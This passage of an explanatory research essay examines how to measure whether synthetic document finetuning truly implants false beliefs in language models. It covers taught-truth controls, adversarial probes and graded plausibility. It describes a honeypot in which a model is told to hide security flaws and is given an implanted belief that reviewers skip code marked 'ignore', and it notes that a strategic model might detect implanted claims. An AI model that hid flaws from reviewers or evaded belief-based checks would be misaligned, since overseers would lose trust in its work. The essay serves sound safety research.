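where *s* is the share of agreeing answers, as before.

Plausibility remains a problem because the unmodified model may already favour one version. Suppose it supports the regime's fall, which is true, in 30% of its scored answers and the failed uprising, which is false, in 70%. After training, copy A supports the fall in 90% of its answers and copy B supports the failed uprising in 95%. By final score, the truth looks 5 points shallower, but training moved copy A further. Copy A's odds in favour of its version rose 21-fold, from 3 to 7 up to 9 to 1, while copy B's rose about 8-fold, from 7 to 3 up to 19 to 1.

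Neither number is wrong. The final scores show how firmly each copy holds its version, and the change in odds shows how much the training did. To see whether anything besides plausibility separates true and false versions, the researcher needs more events, chosen so that the true version is the likelier one about half the time. If a second event has an unsurprising true version, it might score 0.96 against 0.89 for the false version. The average difference over the two events is then

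(−0.05 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.01

and the advantage of plausibility has largely cancelled out.

With many balanced events and equally good documents, this average should be close to zero, because the fine-tuned model has no information about which versions are true. The swap therefore also tests the documents. A persistent advantage for the true versions would suggest that the false universe contexts contain contradictions, or that the model writing the documents was less consistent when it had information that the events were false.

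Slocum and colleagues did not report such a swap, but they did use truths taught by fine-tuning in an experiment on the model's internal representations.

### The adversarial probe experiment

An ordinary truth probe may label the cake claim true just because the claim resembles textbook statements. Slocum and colleagues used the adversarial probe to test whether any single direction in the model's activations could still separate implanted falsehoods from truths, including falsehoods the probe was not trained on.

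The probe's 60 subjects were the 20 false and 20 true claims implanted in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, plus the 20 untaught subjects. Each implanted claim had 40,000 documents, for a total of 1.6 million documents, or about 800 million tokens. For every subject, the probe used activations from layer 15, about halfway through the network, on multiple-choice questions followed by a right or a wrong answer. Each subject was held out in turn to test a probe trained on the other 59.

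With the taught truths included, a probe can't succeed by labeling everything from the synthetic documents false. That rule would be right about the 20 taught falsehoods but wrong about the 20 taught truths, so the probe has to use something else that the false statements share.

The probe labelled most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. Those five claims contradict some pretraining text, but only about matters like a single vote in Kansas, so they conflict with much less of it than the cake claim does. Five is too few to estimate reliably how often the probe misses claims of this kind.

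We should expect a probe to miss false after-cutoff claims. In their summary, Slocum and colleagues write that an accurate probe would suggest that the model's representations "know" whether implanted statements are really true. That reading makes sense for the cake claim, since the model has read thousands of correct recipes. It can't apply to an event the model has read about only in the synthetic documents. A probe that caught false after-cutoff claims would have to be relying on their poor fit or some flaw in their documents.

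The result is still informative because the same probe correctly identified truths the model had learned in pretraining, even on subjects the probe had not been trained on. The after-cutoff falsehoods therefore resembled ordinary knowledge closely enough for the probe to classify them as true. This shows that SDF can give a claim such a representation when nothing in the model contradicts it.

Two features of the set-up limit how far the result applies to the main experiments. The first is that this model was taught 20 falsehoods, whereas each copy of Llama 3.3 70B in the main experiments received one claim. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that a linear probe has more trouble separating true statements from false ones after a model is trained on false facts than after it is trained on neutral information. If the 20 falsehoods had blurred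 the model's distinction between true and false, the probe could have missed the implanted claims for a reason unrelated to their depth. The probe's high accuracy on the untaught subjects makes this unlikely to be the main explanation.

The other is that, to save computation, Slocum and colleagues left out the ordinary web pages they normally mix into the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies models trained on five of the same false claims, including the cake claim. Adding unrelated pretraining text or using fewer synthetic documents weakened the traces that training left in those models' activations. The probe may therefore have had stronger traces of fine-tuning to detect than the usual recipe would have left. The taught truths had the same traces, but traces tied to particular topics or wording might not have cancelled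 out in the comparison.

### The rerun without taught truths

Slocum and colleagues then repeated the experiment without training the probe on the taught truths. This allowed the probe to use the shortcut, so it could detect a falsehood either because the activations looked like those for false statements or because they looked like the result of recent training on synthetic documents.

The probe became better at catching false claims about events before the cutoff, although two of the five still passed to a substantial degree. All the claims about events after the cutoff still passed. The improvement suggests that SDF leaves detectable traces separate from truth, and that the taught truths had been preventing the probe from relying on those traces. However, the improvement is small and was measured on few claims. The rerun trained the probe on a third fewer subjects, but that would normally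 make a probe worse, so it probably doesn't explain the gain. Replacing the taught truths with 20 more untaught subjects would have kept the amount of training data the same.

It is puzzling that the probe missed the after-cutoff claims, because they came from the same pipeline as the inverse cube law of gravity, with as many documents. If all SDF claims carried a strong common mark, a probe that was free to use it should have caught these too. One explanation is that the probe depends on conflict with older knowledge. When the model processes a statement about inverse cube gravity, its activations may reflect both the synthetic documents and the physics textbooks they contradict, but a statement about a new event has nothing older to contradict. Another explanation is that some of the after-cutoff claims labelled false were true, which the published list of claims does not rule out.

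### What the probe responds to

Slocum and colleagues trained an adversarial probe on all 60 subjects to see which properties it was using. The probe is the direction from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones. They compared it with the components of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into more interpretable parts, and examined the 20 components most strongly aligned with the probe in either direction. They interpreted each component by reading the passages that activated it most.

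Some components responded to false statements, as a truth probe's components should. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, and its activation counted as evidence against truth. The passages that activated it included questions about a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, a trip around the moon at a snail's pace, and an elephant hanging from helium balloons. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may represent some implanted falsehoods partly as "what if" stories. That would be a sign of shallow implanting, because a model can work through the consequences of a hypothetical without accepting it as true.

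Two other components that counted in favour of truth were related to normality. One responded to discussions of typical data points, as opposed to outliers, and to majority social groups. The other responded to descriptions of cautious or traditional choices. Neither has an obvious link to whether a statement is true. Slocum and colleagues connect them to the language of their documents, which often present the implanted claim as unexpected but true. If the probe uses "unsurprising" as a sign of truth, it may be detecting a habit of the model that wrote the documents.

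Testing this explanation requires comparing how often words of surprise appear in the documents for the false claims and in those for the taught truths. Both sets came from the same pipeline, so they may use such words equally often, in which case the words could not separate the two groups. Slocum and colleagues' word counts don't settle this because they compare synthetic documents with ordinary web text. If the documents for the false claims contain more surprise, the control failed to match the documents. If both sets contain the same amount, the probe may be responding to how plausible the claims themselves are to the model.

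A component that responded to classification tasks and to words like "true" and "false" also pushed the probe towards "true", probably because the probe's data consist of multiple-choice answers. No component dominated. On the scale Slocum and colleagues used, the two "normal" components scored 0.34 and 0.31, the hypothetical one −0.26, and a component for false geography and history −0.36. The probe appears to combine some sensitivity to falsehood with sensitivity to several properties that only happened to correlate with falsehood.

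### Why separable does not mean disbelieved

A model's activations at each layer consist of thousands of numbers, which carry information about many things besides truth, including the text's topic and style. Researchers who look for a direction that separates two groups of statements will therefore often find one, whether or not the model uses it. Similarly, a person may remember learning one fact at school and another from last week's newspaper, and believe both.

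Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, show that a model's activations can reflect the order in which it was trained on information. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with a made-up alias, so that the model could not draw on pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Then they asked the model a question about the aliases that was not used in training and averaged its activations for each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

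A probe distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on. Accuracy was about 85% when the experimenters used LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, a set-up closer to Slocum and colleagues'. Simple differences, such as the size of the activations or the model's confidence in its answers, did not explain the result.

A group's position on the line depends on more than the date. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it toward that end. The probe could still detect the order after 30 further passes over all six groups mixed together, but its accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing gives 50%. When they mixed the groups from the start, the probe could not tell them apart.

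These results matter for the taught-true control because if a researcher teaches 20 truths first and 20 falsehoods afterwards, a probe can separate them by training order and appear to detect falsehood. The researcher should therefore shuffle all the documents together in a single run, with the same number for each claim. Even then, the model still learns both the truths and the falsehoods later than a pretraining fact like the one about yeast.

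A timestamp does not show that a model disbelieves a claim, but the model could in principle use it as a reason to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer which of two training stages an alias came from, and it was right about 80% of the time on aliases left out of that fine-tuning, so the model can access this information. Whether models use it without such training is an open question, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask whether a strategic model could use it to find implanted claims. Their experiments used short, artificial facts and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they don't settle the question for larger models.

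A better test of disbelief would change the model's activations and check whether its answers change. The experimenters could remove the direction that the adversarial probe found, or push the activations along it, and ask about the cake claim again. If the model switched between 450°F and 350°F, the direction would play a part in what the model asserts. If its answers stayed the same, the probe would have found a direction that the model does not use to answer the question. This test follows Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a representation counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

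A language model may not have a single hidden belief about whether a claim is true. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of definite beliefs that a researcher can look up. On that view, a claim can be separable in the activations and still guide the model's recipes, code and arguments. The probe result then measures one tendency among several and should be reported next to the behavioural scores.

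Passing the adversarial probe is equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. It means only that a linear probe, trained on 59 other subjects at one layer, did not detect the claim. A more flexible classifier or a probe at a different layer might have detected it.

### Choosing events

This control works only if the model doesn't already know the event, so the first step is to check the model's cutoff, starting with the date published by the developer. Articles about an event continue to appear for years, so a model often has only patchy knowledge of the last months before its cutoff, and later stages of training may have included newer text. A researcher can ask the unmodified model about well-reported events month by month, find the point where its answers become no better than guesses, and leave a margin of several months after that. This check has to be repeated for every model,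 because an event from June 2025 is useless for a model whose pretraining data run into 2026.

The other models in the experiment also have training cutoffs. If the debate opponent's training data covers Assad's fall, the opponent can attack the false version with real details but has to invent its case against the true one. Giving the opponent the universe context of the version it defends makes the two debates more equal.

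Next, researchers should run the full set of tests on the unmodified model, using both versions of each event. The results show how plausible each version is to the model before fine-tuning. The model may decline to answer many questions because the date is too recent, so researchers should report the number of scored answers alongside the score.

Events that are easy to guess make poor controls. If the event is a scheduled summit taking place, the unmodified model may already answer correctly 90% of the time, and we learn very little about the effect of training from a score of 95% after SDF. The result of a close vote or a choice between several similar candidates is a better control, because the unmodified model has no strong basis for predicting one outcome over another.

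The true and false claims must be equally surprising. In Slocum and colleagues' after-cutoff set, the true events were surprising, so the false versions, in which nothing happened, were more plausible before fine-tuning. Comparing them with the true versions would have made falsehoods look easier to implant than they are.

A false version in which nothing happens also leads to odd documents. People write much more about a government that falls than about one that survives, so 40,000 generated documents about a non-event would have to present it as news. It is better for both versions to contain an event of similar size, such as a victory for one party or the other.

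Researchers should then compare the two sets of documents for length, level of detail, technical language and expressions of surprise. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers who build test models with SDF to make sure the generator doesn't describe the claims as surprising, and the same advice applies here. Famous names seem to matter less. When Slocum and colleagues changed the people and institutions in their documents to well-known ones, to fictional ones, or to none, belief in the implanted claims stayed about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests.

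News events also differ in topic from most of the false claims in the study. For the claim about Roman concrete, a new finding in materials science would be a closer control than a change of government. The cake claim has no comparable control, because a true discovery after the cutoff is very unlikely to contradict basic baking knowledge as badly as 450°F does. The taught-true control works best for claims that a model could reasonably accept, and it can't show how a model would have treated a truth as implausible as the cake claim.

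### The published after-cutoff list

Slocum and colleagues list five after-cutoff claims in an appendix, but the list is less clear than it should be. In the main text, they describe the claims as false versions of true events and give the fall of the Assad regime as one of those events. The matching entry fits this description well. In it, the uprising was swiftly crushed in December 2024 and its commander reportedly killed. In another entry, President Trump abandoned his "Liberation Day" tariffs within days and never put them into effect, which also sounds like a version in which the event came to nothing.

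The other three read like news reports of things that happened:

- Attackers killed or injured Minnesota state lawmakers on June 14, 2025, with Representative Melissa Hortman and Senator John Hoffman among the victims.
- Anti-terrorism police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on March 15, 2025, on charges of terrorism, espionage and corruption.
- Physicists at Aalto University announced a new quantum theory of gravity on May 5, 2025.

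The Minnesota attack was real. The University of Cincinnati's *How Minnesota conspiracy theories took over social media* (2025) describes the shootings of two state lawmakers and their spouses and the arrest of a suspect. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Hortman Killing, an Opportunity for Right-Wing Disinformation* reports that Hortman and her husband were killed in June. The entries about İmamoğlu and Aalto are specific enough to check in the same way, but the check needs to cover the details as well as the headline, because a false version could report a real detention with the wrong date or an invented charge.

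The Minnesota entry has at least three possible explanations. First, the list may give the true version by mistake, while the model learned that no attack took place. This fits the description in the main text and the unmodified model's tendency to favour the supposedly false versions, since a model with no information would be unlikely to guess that someone had shot two lawmakers. Second, the one-sentence summary may leave out a false detail in the full universe context. False accounts were easy to find, because politicians and influencers began spreading unfounded claims about the gunman's politics almost immediately. Third, the model may have learned the true version, and the experimenters scored it as a falsehood.

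The explanation matters most for the adversarial probe. If the model learned that no attack took place, the result is still valid and only the list needs correcting. If the false part was a small detail, most of what the model learned was true, and there was little falsehood for the probe to detect. If the model learned the true version, the probe correctly labeled it true, and counting this as an escape would be an error. If the same is true of İmamoğlu and Aalto, only two of the five after-cutoff claims on the list would be false, and the probe would have trained on several subjects with the wrong labels.

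The paper does not make clear which of these is right. Its main text gives one example of an after-cutoff claim, that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, but this doesn't resolve the question because the claim is missing from the appendix's list. Until we know which versions the model was taught, the finding that every after-cutoff falsehood passed the probe is less secure than the finding that most of the implausible falsehoods failed. Future studies could avoid the problem by printing both versions of each event, marking the one the model learned, and citing a news report that supports the true one.

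## Implanted claims of graded plausibility

A researcher who implants a single false claim can't tell how much of the claim's score is due to SDF and how much to the choice of claim. SDF may look nearly as good as pretraining if the claim is that Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf, but the same procedure with the same number of documents will look much worse if the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

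A graded set of claims shows how scores fall as claims become less plausible. The researcher implants many claims in the same way, ranging from believable to absurd, and measures how plausible each one is to the unmodified model. Plausibility was one of six unknown terms in the comparison between yeast and cakes. With a graded set, the researcher can judge whether the cake claim scored well or badly for something so unlikely, and can roughly estimate how much of the gap between the yeast and cake scores plausibility could explain. The set can't show how SDF compares with pretraining, because the model learned every claim in it through SDF.

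### From three categories to four

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, asked whether SDF works for any claim or only for those a model already finds plausible. They chose twelve false claims, four in each of three categories:

- Events after the knowledge cutoff. In one claim, a Jeju Air plane with 181 people aboard landed safely at Muan airport in South Korea in December 2024. In reality it crashed and 179 of them died.
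- Events before the cutoff. One claim makes Saudi Arabia one of twelve countries bidding for the 2034 football World Cup, when it was the only bidder.
- Egregiously false claims. These include the cake and gravity claims, and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location.

They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on sets of 40,000 documents and repeated the tests on three other models, including Llama 3.3 70B. A four-option question tested whether the model had learned what the documents said, a two-option question set the false version against the true one, and another question was open-ended. The hardest test was the direct comparison of the true and false universe contexts.

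Training made the models choose the false version more often in every category. But scores on the hardest test were lower for before-cutoff events than for after-cutoff events, and lowest for egregious claims. Wang and colleagues conclude that SDF can implant all but the most implausible claims.

One unusual claim can distort the average of a category that has only four. The egregious claims include the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, which is much easier to accept than arithmetic that changes with location, because astronomers do occasionally find dwarf planets. If the planet claim scored 100% and the other three scored 20% each, the category would average 40%, twice the score of those three claims.

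Slocum and colleagues doubled the set to 24 claims and added a category for technical falsehoods that sound right at first.

| Category | Claims | Example | What contradicts it in the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | 5 | The uprising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing specific |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no general knowledge |
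| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The uneven counts affect any overall average. Suppose the four categories score 95%, 92%, 90% and 60%, in the order of the table. The average over all 24 claims is 80%, but the average over the four categories is 84%. With fewer egregious claims, the same method would have a higher overall average, so the category scores are more informative.

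The error bars in Slocum and colleagues' plots show the standard deviation across claims, which measures how much individual claims differ. The uncertainty of a category's average is smaller. If five claims have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is about 9 points, which is still large enough to hide a modest difference between, say, subtle claims and before-cutoff events.

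### Results by category

In the downstream tasks that tested generality, SDF models consistently used the implanted claims, except for the egregious claims. Some claims also affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, belief in the false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The results for robustness were similar. A warning that the model had just learned something false lowered belief only slightly overall. When Slocum and colleagues asked the models to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted claim, the models usually missed them, except in texts about the least plausible claims. The models also kept their beliefs through the four-turn debate in most categories, but they abandoned some egregious claims. The ordinary truth probe gave the same ordering, and the adversarial probe missed only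 claims about events.

The gravity claim shows that a category's score depends on the kind of test. A copy of Llama solved physics problems with the inverse cube law but called the law false when criticising a text. Wang and colleagues had found the same split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the false law in a physics problem but recognised the true one when it read both universe contexts. A model can solve a physics problem without considering whether the law is right, whereas criticising a text or comparing the two contexts prompts it to consider this. When a claim is plausible, the model finds little to object to even when prompted in this way, so the two kinds of test should agree more closely.

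A model's use of a claim can therefore be weak evidence that the claim is deeply implanted. Wang and colleagues tested this with a honeypot, a situation designed to make a misbehaving model give itself away. They implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment, then instructed the model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, which would have helped a reviewer find the flaws. Yet it scored near zero on the hardest test, meaning that it nearly always recognised the claim as false when it compared the two accounts. Putting the claim in the model's instructions, without SDF, also led it to add the comments. An egregious claim that scores well on downstream tasks may be no more deeply implanted than this one.

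Longer reasoning seems to favour whichever version of a claim the model initially found more plausible. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff categories, and examined its written reasoning. The model switched between the true and false versions in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true version for egregious claims and to the false version for the more plausible ones.

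Some changes to the training or the prompt reduced belief only in egregious claims. When Slocum and colleagues labelled every training document as synthetic and false, belief in the egregious claims fell and belief in the other claims hardly changed. Repeating the implanted claim in the SDF model's instructions slightly increased belief in subtle and before-cutoff claims, but substantially reduced belief in egregious ones.

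Some of this contrast may come from the scale, because plausible claims start near the top. Dividing the odds by 2.7 lowers a claim from 95% to 87.5%, a loss of 7.5 points, but lowers a claim at 60% to 36%, a loss of 24 points. Before concluding that labels affect only egregious claims, a researcher should check whether the contrast still holds in log-odds.

### Measuring plausibility before training

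Slocum and colleagues assigned claims to categories with rules of thumb that roughly track how hard a claim is to implant. This makes the main result partly circular, since they may have called a claim egregious because they expected it to resist SDF. They also tried two measurements on the unmodified model, which avoid this problem.

One measure of plausibility was the unmodified model's own rating of each claim, on a scale from 1 (impossible) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). These ratings only weakly predicted the scores after SDF.

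The other measure uses the two-option questions. The experimenters record the probability that the unmodified model gives to each option, rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, and average the logarithm for the false option over the questions. For example, if the model gives 0.06 to "450°F" and 0.54 to "350°F", the rescaled probability of the false option is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10, and its natural logarithm is −2.3. This measure did much better, with an *r*² near 0.6 for most tests. (*r*² is the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for.)

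The difference probably has two causes. First, a rating is what the model writes about its confidence, which Hase and colleagues distinguish from the probability it gives to an answer, and the two can disagree. Second, a rating concerns the claim alone, while a belief rate compares the claim with a rival. A model might give low ratings to both the fall of the Assad regime and the failure of the uprising because both are surprising, but still clearly favor one of them in two-option questions.

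Averaging logarithms heavily weights questions on which the model is nearly certain. If the false option has a probability of 0.5 on one question and 0.0005 on another, the ordinary average is about 0.25, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of about 0.016. A single question that makes the falsehood obvious can therefore make the whole claim look implausible, so researchers should also examine each question separately.

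### Predicting a score

To relate plausibility to the score after SDF, Slocum and colleagues fitted a fractional logit model. It is an S-shaped curve for outcomes that are shares between 0 and 1. A straight line would be unsuitable because it could predict a belief rate of 110%. In its usual form, the model is

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*))

where *x* is the average log-probability of the false option, *a* sets the general level of the scores, and *b* sets how quickly they fall as claims become less plausible. Slocum and colleagues describe their version as having a single parameter, presumably counting only *b*. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so a curve with a positive *b* and no *a* could not predict any score above 50%.

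Suppose *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.8, which are invented values. The unmodified model gives the failed uprising a probability of 0.40 and the 450°F oven a probability of 0.01. Then:

- For the uprising, *x* = −0.92, so *a* + *bx* = 2.27 and the predicted score is 0.91.
- For the cake claim, *x* = −4.61, so *a* + *bx* = −0.68 and the predicted score is 0.34.

If the uprising scores 0.85 and the cake claim 0.80, the uprising has the higher belief rate but falls 6 points short of its prediction, while the cake claim exceeds its prediction by 46 points. The researcher can then look for what besides plausibility helped the cake claim, perhaps better documents or an easier set of questions.

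An *r*² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and the estimate is uncertain because it is based on 24 claims. A rough calculation that treats the fit as an ordinary correlation gives a 95% interval for *r*² of about 0.3 to 0.8. The result is good evidence that plausibility matters, but it is too imprecise to show, for instance, that plausibility matters more in a debate than in a Fermi estimate.

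Using *r*² to judge how well SDF works on plausible claims has a more basic problem. If training had no effect, the model's initial preferences would predict its final scores even better, because the model would be the same before and after. Some of the 0.6 must reflect preferences the model already had. The two-option questions are also used as one of the tests after training, so any quirk in their wording would affect both the initial preferences and the final scores on that test. To find out whether plausibility makes a claim easier to implant, researchers also need to predict the change in score. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* examines the related question of whether a model's prior affects how strongly a belief resists change.

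### How many documents each category needs

Belief usually emerges by 10,000 documents, and at that number the subtle and before-cutoff claims already scored high on open-ended and two-option questions. Scores for the egregious claims and scores on the hardest test kept rising up to 40,000 documents, the most that Slocum and colleagues tried.

The gap between categories therefore depends on when training stops. At 10,000 documents, egregious claims may appear much less deeply implanted than plausible ones, while at 40,000 the gap may be much smaller. A study that tests only one document count measures the gap at a single point on these curves.

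An alternative is to report how many documents a claim needs to reach a chosen belief rate, such as 50%. Suppose the belief rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents. If the Roman concrete claim scores 30% with 2,000 documents and 70% with 10,000, it reaches 50% at √(2,000 × 10,000), or about 4,500. If the cake claim scores 20% with 10,000 documents and 80% with 40,000, it reaches 50% at 20,000, about four and a half times as many. This ratio still separates the two claims when both end up above 90%.

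But this approach also has limits. Claims about events after the training cutoff often start above the 50% target, so they need a higher one. Adding documents usually increases variety as well as the number of training steps, and variety matters more for implausible claims. For an egregious claim, training once on 20,000 different documents is therefore not equivalent to training ten times on 2,000.

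### Claims that start with a high score

Claims about events after the model's training cutoff often score high before SDF, as Wang and colleagues also found, so the final score alone is a poor measure of SDF's effect.

Three numbers describe the result more fully. Let *b* now be the share of scored answers in which the unmodified model agrees with the claim, and *f* the same share after training. The raw score is *f*, the gain is *f* − *b*, and the gain as a share of the room left is

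(*f* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The three can each favour a different claim, as in this invented example:

| Claim | Before | After | Gain | Share of room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed uprising (after cutoff) | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Roman concrete (subtle) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 450°F oven (egregious) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The uprising claim has the highest raw score, the oven claim has the largest gain, and the concrete claim has the largest gain as a share of the gain possible for it. The uprising and oven claims are level on this last measure, though their raw scores differ by 14 points.

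The raw score is still the one to compare with a fact from pretraining. The gain measures what the training did, but it counts every point equally, which puts claims with a high starting score at a disadvantage. The share of room left corrects for this. It gives the fraction of answers that went against the claim before training and now support it, assuming that no answers moved the other way.

The share becomes erratic when the unmodified model already agrees with the claim in nearly every answer. If it agrees in 38 of 40 scored answers, only two more can agree. One more agreeing answer then gives a share of 50%, two more give 100%, and two fewer give −100%. Choosing another claim is better than relying on such a number.

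Refusals complicate all three. On the open-ended questions about events after the cutoff, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time because of the date, while the SDF models declined about 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both leave these refusals out of the score. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the unmodified model answers 50 and supports the claim in 35, while the SDF model answers 80 and supports it in 72. The belief rate rises 20 points, from 70% to 90%, but support as a share of all 100 questions rises 37 points, from 35% to 72%. SDF also taught the model to answer more often, which the standard belief rate leaves out.

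### What else changes between categories

The categories are meant to differ in plausibility, but they also differ in genre and subject. The claims about events before and after the cutoff resemble news, with people, dates and votes, whereas the gravity claim comes from a textbook and the cake claim from a recipe. A model may learn the news-like claims more easily because many synthetic documents imitate news articles, or it may know more about physics than about golf.

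The amount of contrary evidence in the training data also varies, from none for an event after the training cutoff to a vast number of texts for a claim that contradicts the inverse square law. Less plausible claims usually face more contrary evidence, but not always. An obscure claim may sound absurd even though no training text contradicts it, and a wrong date for a famous event may sound reasonable even though thousands of texts give the right one.

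Some claims are also easier to check by reasoning than others. Neptune is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under the inverse square law, its year should last about 164 Earth years (30^1.5), which is close to the true figure. Under an inverse cube law fitted to the Earth's orbit, it would last about 900 (30²). A model that knows the length of Neptune's year can find this contradiction with a short calculation, and so can its opponent in a debate. No calculation would show whether a golfer accepted an offer. Egregious claims might therefore do badly in debates partly because they are easy to argue against.

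A researcher can separate some of these factors by varying plausibility within one topic. They could write versions of the cake documents that recommend 375°F, 400°F, 450°F and 600°F, and train a separate copy of the model on each version. The contrary recipes, the questions and most of the wording would stay the same. The temperatures must differ enough from 350°F for the judge to tell the versions apart, and supporting details such as burn times would have to change with them.

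Experimenters can also vary the contrary evidence while keeping the claim the same. The claim that the Jeju Air plane landed safely is after-cutoff for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but before-cutoff for a model whose pretraining data include 2025. Giving the same documents to an older and a newer model would show how much harder the claim becomes to implant when the pretraining data cover the crash. The two models will differ in other respects, so several such pairs would be more convincing than one.

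### A bank of ten thousand claims

Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger reuse the four categories on a much larger scale in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. Their bank contains 10,280 false claims in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to weather, with equal numbers in each category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the claims, and each has a matching true statement. The four examples they print to define the categories all concern physics:

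- Egregious: light travels more slowly than sound in air.
- Subtle: Newton first stated his second law as *F* = *ma* in 1687.
- Before cutoff: physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012 with a mass of 122.5 GeV/*c*², well below the measured value.
- After cutoff: in March 2026, the physics laboratory CERN announced a new fundamental force called the "chrono force".

With so many claims, a researcher can compare categories within a single subject; 24 claims are too few for this. If the claims were spread evenly, each combination of subject and category would contain about 83. For the three categories other than after-cutoff claims, the matching true statement can serve as a reference fact on the same topic, if the model knows it. For an after-cutoff claim, a researcher could teach the model the true statement with SDF and use it as a taught-true control. Some of these true statements need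 checking first, because the training data include a discovery dated December 2026, which was still in the future when Sutradhar and Roger wrote about it.

They used the bank for prompt-conditioned SDF, a method meant to avoid a separate training run for each claim. During training, one model reads documents about many different claims, each preceded by a prompt that gives the document's claim in a special tag. A researcher can then put a new claim in the tag, and the model is supposed to treat it as existing knowledge. The belief rate of their main model, Qwen3-8B, on simple questions about claims it had not been trained on rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training claims and 86% with 10,000.

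This belief rate is stricter than the one Slocum and colleagues use. An answer counts as belief only if the model acts on the claim and never mentions the tag or the prompt as the claim's source, even in its written reasoning. The rate is also a share of all answers, so ambiguous answers lower it instead of being excluded.

On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the new method nearly matched ordinary SDF for egregious, subtle and before-cutoff claims. It did worse than ordinary SDF on after-cutoff claims in every test, although these are usually easy to implant with SDF. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no other information about such events, so it attributes the claim to the prompt. A model given the claim about Newton can connect it with much other information about him and present it as ordinary knowledge. When the claim is that Tom Hanks retired in February 2026, the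 tag is the only source, and the model is likely to mention the tag. After ordinary SDF, the information is in the model's parameters and there is no prompt to cite.

Doubt may therefore explain little of the low scores for after-cutoff claims. A model that writes "the provided facts state that Hanks has retired" and then plans around his retirement is using the claim, but the scoring rule counts the answer as a failure. Sutradhar and Roger plot such answers separately, so readers can distinguish a model that names its source from one that rejects the claim. When users challenged the model's answers, after-cutoff claims were again among the weakest, along with egregious ones.

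The after-cutoff category also contains different kinds of claims in the two studies. In Slocum and colleagues' set, the false version was often that nothing had happened. In the larger bank, it can be a spectacular discovery such as the chrono force, which contradicts no report in the model's training data but conflicts with much of physics. This doesn't affect Sutradhar and Roger's comparison between their method and ordinary SDF, because both used claims from the same bank. Comparing after-cutoff scores between the two studies would require the log-probability of each claim, since the category specifies only the claim's date.

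## The same claim under different training

A high score can mean that a claim is deeply implanted or that the test is easy to pass. To find out which, a researcher can keep the cake claim and change how the model gets it, for example by putting it in a prompt, editing the parameters directly or training on other texts. The topic, the claim's plausibility and the number of recipes that contradict it stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the scores.

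### The unmodified model and the prompted model

The unmodified model provides the baseline scores. It should be tested on the challenges as well as the plain questions, because a challenge can change a model's answers even when no claim has been implanted. For example, one test asks the model to find the error in a text that recommends 450°F. If reading that text leads the unmodified model to accept the recommendation in 15% of its scored answers, up to 15 points of the implanted model's score may come from the text.

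A model that only reads the claim in its prompt is a known shallow case. Its parameters haven't changed, so it keeps everything it learned about 350°F. It should therefore score well below a model that holds the claim deeply on any test of depth. Suppose SDF scores 85% on recipe tasks and 80% in a debate, while prompting scores 83% and 30%. The two methods differ by 50 points in the debate but by only 2 on the recipe tasks, so a high score on the recipe tasks alone is not evidence of depth.

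Slocum and colleagues tried to make prompting work well. For each claim, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before the conversation starts) that were as convincing as possible. They kept the prompt that worked best when the model had to choose between the true and false universe contexts. Pasting the false universe context into the system prompt worked less well.

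With the best prompt, Llama readily used the false claims in the generality tests, so these tests alone can't distinguish SDF from prompting. The robustness tests can, because the warning that the model had just learned something false lowered belief only slightly after SDF but substantially after prompting.

In one example, the false claim was that Kansas voters passed an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution. The prompted model first answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The experimenters then told it that this answer came from another model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with the answer. It replied that voters had rejected the amendment, with 59% against. The SDF model, given the same task, disputed a minor point about the status of a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

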